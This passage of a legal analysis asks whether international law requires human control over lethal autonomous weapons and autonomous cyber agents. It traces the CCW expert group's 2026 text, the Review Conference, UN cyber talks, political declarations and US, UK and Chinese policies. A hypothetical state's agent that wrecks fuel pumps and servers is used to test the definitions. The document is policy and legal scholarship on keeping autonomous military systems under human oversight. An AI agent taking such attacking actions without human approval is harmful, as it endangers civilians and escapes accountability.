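| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the system sufficiently | none of these terms remains | A would have needed some account of why the agent chose a command |
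| No use if the state cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | removed | A could not have attacked a server whose other customers it could not identify, if this left the effects unforeseeable |
| No material change to targets or mission without a person's action or approval | removed | the agent could not have added the backup storage to its targets |
| A limit on the number of engagements | removed | a cap on how many pumps or servers it could attack |
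| "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" | a second program might count as the control |

The changed word order in the last row caused one of the sharpest disputes. In 2025, Pakistan had proposed that human judgement cover questions such as whether civilian harm is excessive, and that human control mean the practical ability to act on the answers. Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new word order could let a machine exercise control without any human involvement.

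On the rule about anticipating effects, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from available information, but does not require an attacker to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States thought the clause duplicated another. Austria replied that the clause only restated existing law and that nobody had challenged it for years. Israel has a point about proportionality, but Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit its effects as the law requires, and a non-binding report does not change that. Deleting the clause only means that lawyers cannot cite the report as new agreement on the point.

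Türkiye made the report even harder to use as evidence of custom. According to the United Nations transcript of the session before adoption, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. The delegate added that, by accepting the word "must", Türkiye was not admitting that the paragraphs reflected settled custom. One state's reservation would not prevent a custom from forming among the others, but it shows that joining the consensus did not necessarily mean accepting a legal duty.

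Even so, Jensen drew on states' disagreement in 2020, and his critics can now cite a later text in which every party accepted that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, at least for the systems the text describes.

### Whether it covers software that acts only through networks

Paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

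A's agent fits this description badly. The description requires a weapon, and states disagree about whether malicious code is one. It also requires a capability to kill, and burning out fuel pumps would not usually kill anyone. The corresponding phrase in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* mentioned only a system that can identify, select and engage a target. Adding loss of life excludes most of the cyber operations that states conduct against each other.

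The chair's explanation suggests the opposite. He recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that the purpose the system was designed for is irrelevant. A general-purpose agent that can burn out pumps could probably also open the valves at a chemical plant. If its code counts as a weapon, the description might cover the agent regardless of its orders.

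Governments probably did not mean to go so far, since delegates had earlier avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. According to UNODA (2026), the scenarios UNIDIR prepared for the 2026 sessions cover air, land and sea.

An earlier draft would not have covered AI that merely advises on targets either, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Software that works together with a physical weapon may count as part of an autonomous weapon system. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components the weapon needs to work. The final wording may include much looser combinations, although the chair thought the meaning was unchanged. Suppose A's agent breaks into the cameras at an air base and passes a pilot's location to a drone that strikes without an operator. The agent could well be part of an autonomous weapon system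 that day, but fall outside the description when it wrecks the base's fuel pumps the next day.

According to the chair, a system may also fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, but not if they only give it a category to search. An agent told to find whatever networks supply B's air force would therefore not be excluded on this ground. The agent sent to burn out the pumps at one depot probably would be, even though it cut off a city's water.

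### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had already counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Jurist reports that during the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

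The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia contended that existing law was enough. Either could block a decision, because the parties decide by consensus. Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

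The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Some of the 98 states may want a treaty because they think existing law does not require human control, and others because they want to write down a requirement they think already exists. Their support for a treaty therefore does not show that human control is already law. Despite Russia's vote-blocking, its delegate said in September that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the law of armed conflict, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. On that view, a state must ensure human control, but other states could hardly ever say that it had provided too little.

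### The UN talks on cyber security

A separate UN working group discussed the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. States adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report treats AI mainly as a source of new threats and vulnerabilities, and also raises the security of AI systems and their training data. States reaffirmed that international law applies to their use of computer networks, but they set no standard for how closely people must control autonomous software or how well they must understand it.

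A permanent body called the Global Mechanism replaced the working group in 2026 and, like its predecessor, works by consensus. Its mandate covers threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less expertise, but contains no separate rule for operations that run without human direction.

Governments have thus discussed autonomy mostly in a forum on physical weapons. They have discussed cyber operations mostly in a separate forum, which has produced little on human control. The ICRC has pressed for rules on autonomy in physical weapons, for example in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which it issued during the Review Conference.

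### Broader promises about military AI

Political declarations about military AI come closer to covering A's agent, because they are not limited to weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the support of more than 50 states. Those states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to sufficiently understand its capabilities and limitations and to guard against automation bias. This undertaking would cover a cyber agent on any ordinary reading.

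The declaration has no legal force, however, and neither Russia nor China has joined it. Support for such texts also seems to be fading. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "Blueprint for Action" at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, but China abstained. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the resulting document, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend the UN's first exchange on the subject, in June 2026.

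### National policies

The best-known national policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An American autonomous cyber agent built to burn out pumps would therefore not need the approval from senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons. For the weapons it covers, designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari, writing in 2026, still cites the version of 25 January 2023 and points out that it defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to operators is a human one.

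The law of armed conflict still applies to American agents, and in 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI, including that staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. But the exclusion matters for customary law, because a government that thought the law required human judgement over every autonomous attack would have little reason to leave cyber capabilities out of its main policy on the subject, unless it dealt with them in secret orders.

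Britain's approach to human control covers the whole life of a system. In a 2018 paper for the weapons talks, it described "touchpoints" at which people shape what a weapon will do, from its design and testing to the choice of target and the review afterwards. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain's National Cyber Force has separately promised that its operations will be accountable, precise and calibrated. The lifecycle approach would suit a cyber agent that nobody can supervise second by second. But Britain has presented it as policy, and it does not specify how much involvement a particular context requires.

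China would ban only a very narrow category of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features, as the paper seems to imply, one with an off switch would fall outside the category. In September 2026 China said at the weapons talks that it supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies, but only through negotiations by consensus.

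### What the American and Chinese leaders said

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported his remark that month, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had used much the same phrase about AI in general since 2023.

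Bessent's version would cover a cyber attack if a military used AI to decide on it, but "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or that one signed an order a month earlier. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in 2024, both governments recorded in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was not a treaty either, but other states could at least tell what the two sides had agreed on.

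An oral promise can bind a state. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. However, the court required a clear intention to be bound, and a minister's summary of a conversation that the other side describes differently falls well short of showing one.

### How much of this counts for cyber operations

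A lawyer can reasonably argue that states accept some human control over lethal autonomous weapons as necessary to comply with the law. The consensus text supports this, and even Russia agrees in general terms. The argument that human control is a separate legal duty is weaker, because several governments accepted the text on the understanding that it added nothing to existing law.

For software that acts only through networks, the argument fails at the first element, state practice. States reveal very little about how they use autonomous cyber capabilities, and according to the Commission's commentary to its 2018 conclusions, conduct that a state keeps secret can hardly contribute to a custom until other states learn of it. Before that, they cannot accept, imitate or protest against it. Leaked or published plans for programmes such as ECHOTRIBBLE show what a military wants to build, but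 not whether its officers approve each attack or believe the law requires them to.

A state's silence can count as acceptance of a practice only if the state knew about the practice and the circumstances called for a reaction. The lack of protests is therefore not enough to infer that states consider unsupervised agents lawful, just as the lack of known attacks by such agents is not enough to infer a ban.

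There is also little evidence that states believe they are legally bound. The promises that would cover cyber agents are political, and the weapons text, which comes nearest to legal language, was probably not written with such agents in mind. A customary rule can form quickly only if state practice is extensive and nearly uniform, particularly among the states the rule would affect most. Those include the United States, Russia and China, which have been the least willing to commit themselves.

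Governments could make their legal positions clearer without negotiating a treaty. They could publish the conditions under which they let agents act alone and say which of these conditions they regard as legal duties. They could also give legal reasons when they complain about each other's software. In 2018 the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", language close to that of the law of armed conflict, but it did not accuse Russia of breaking any particular rule.
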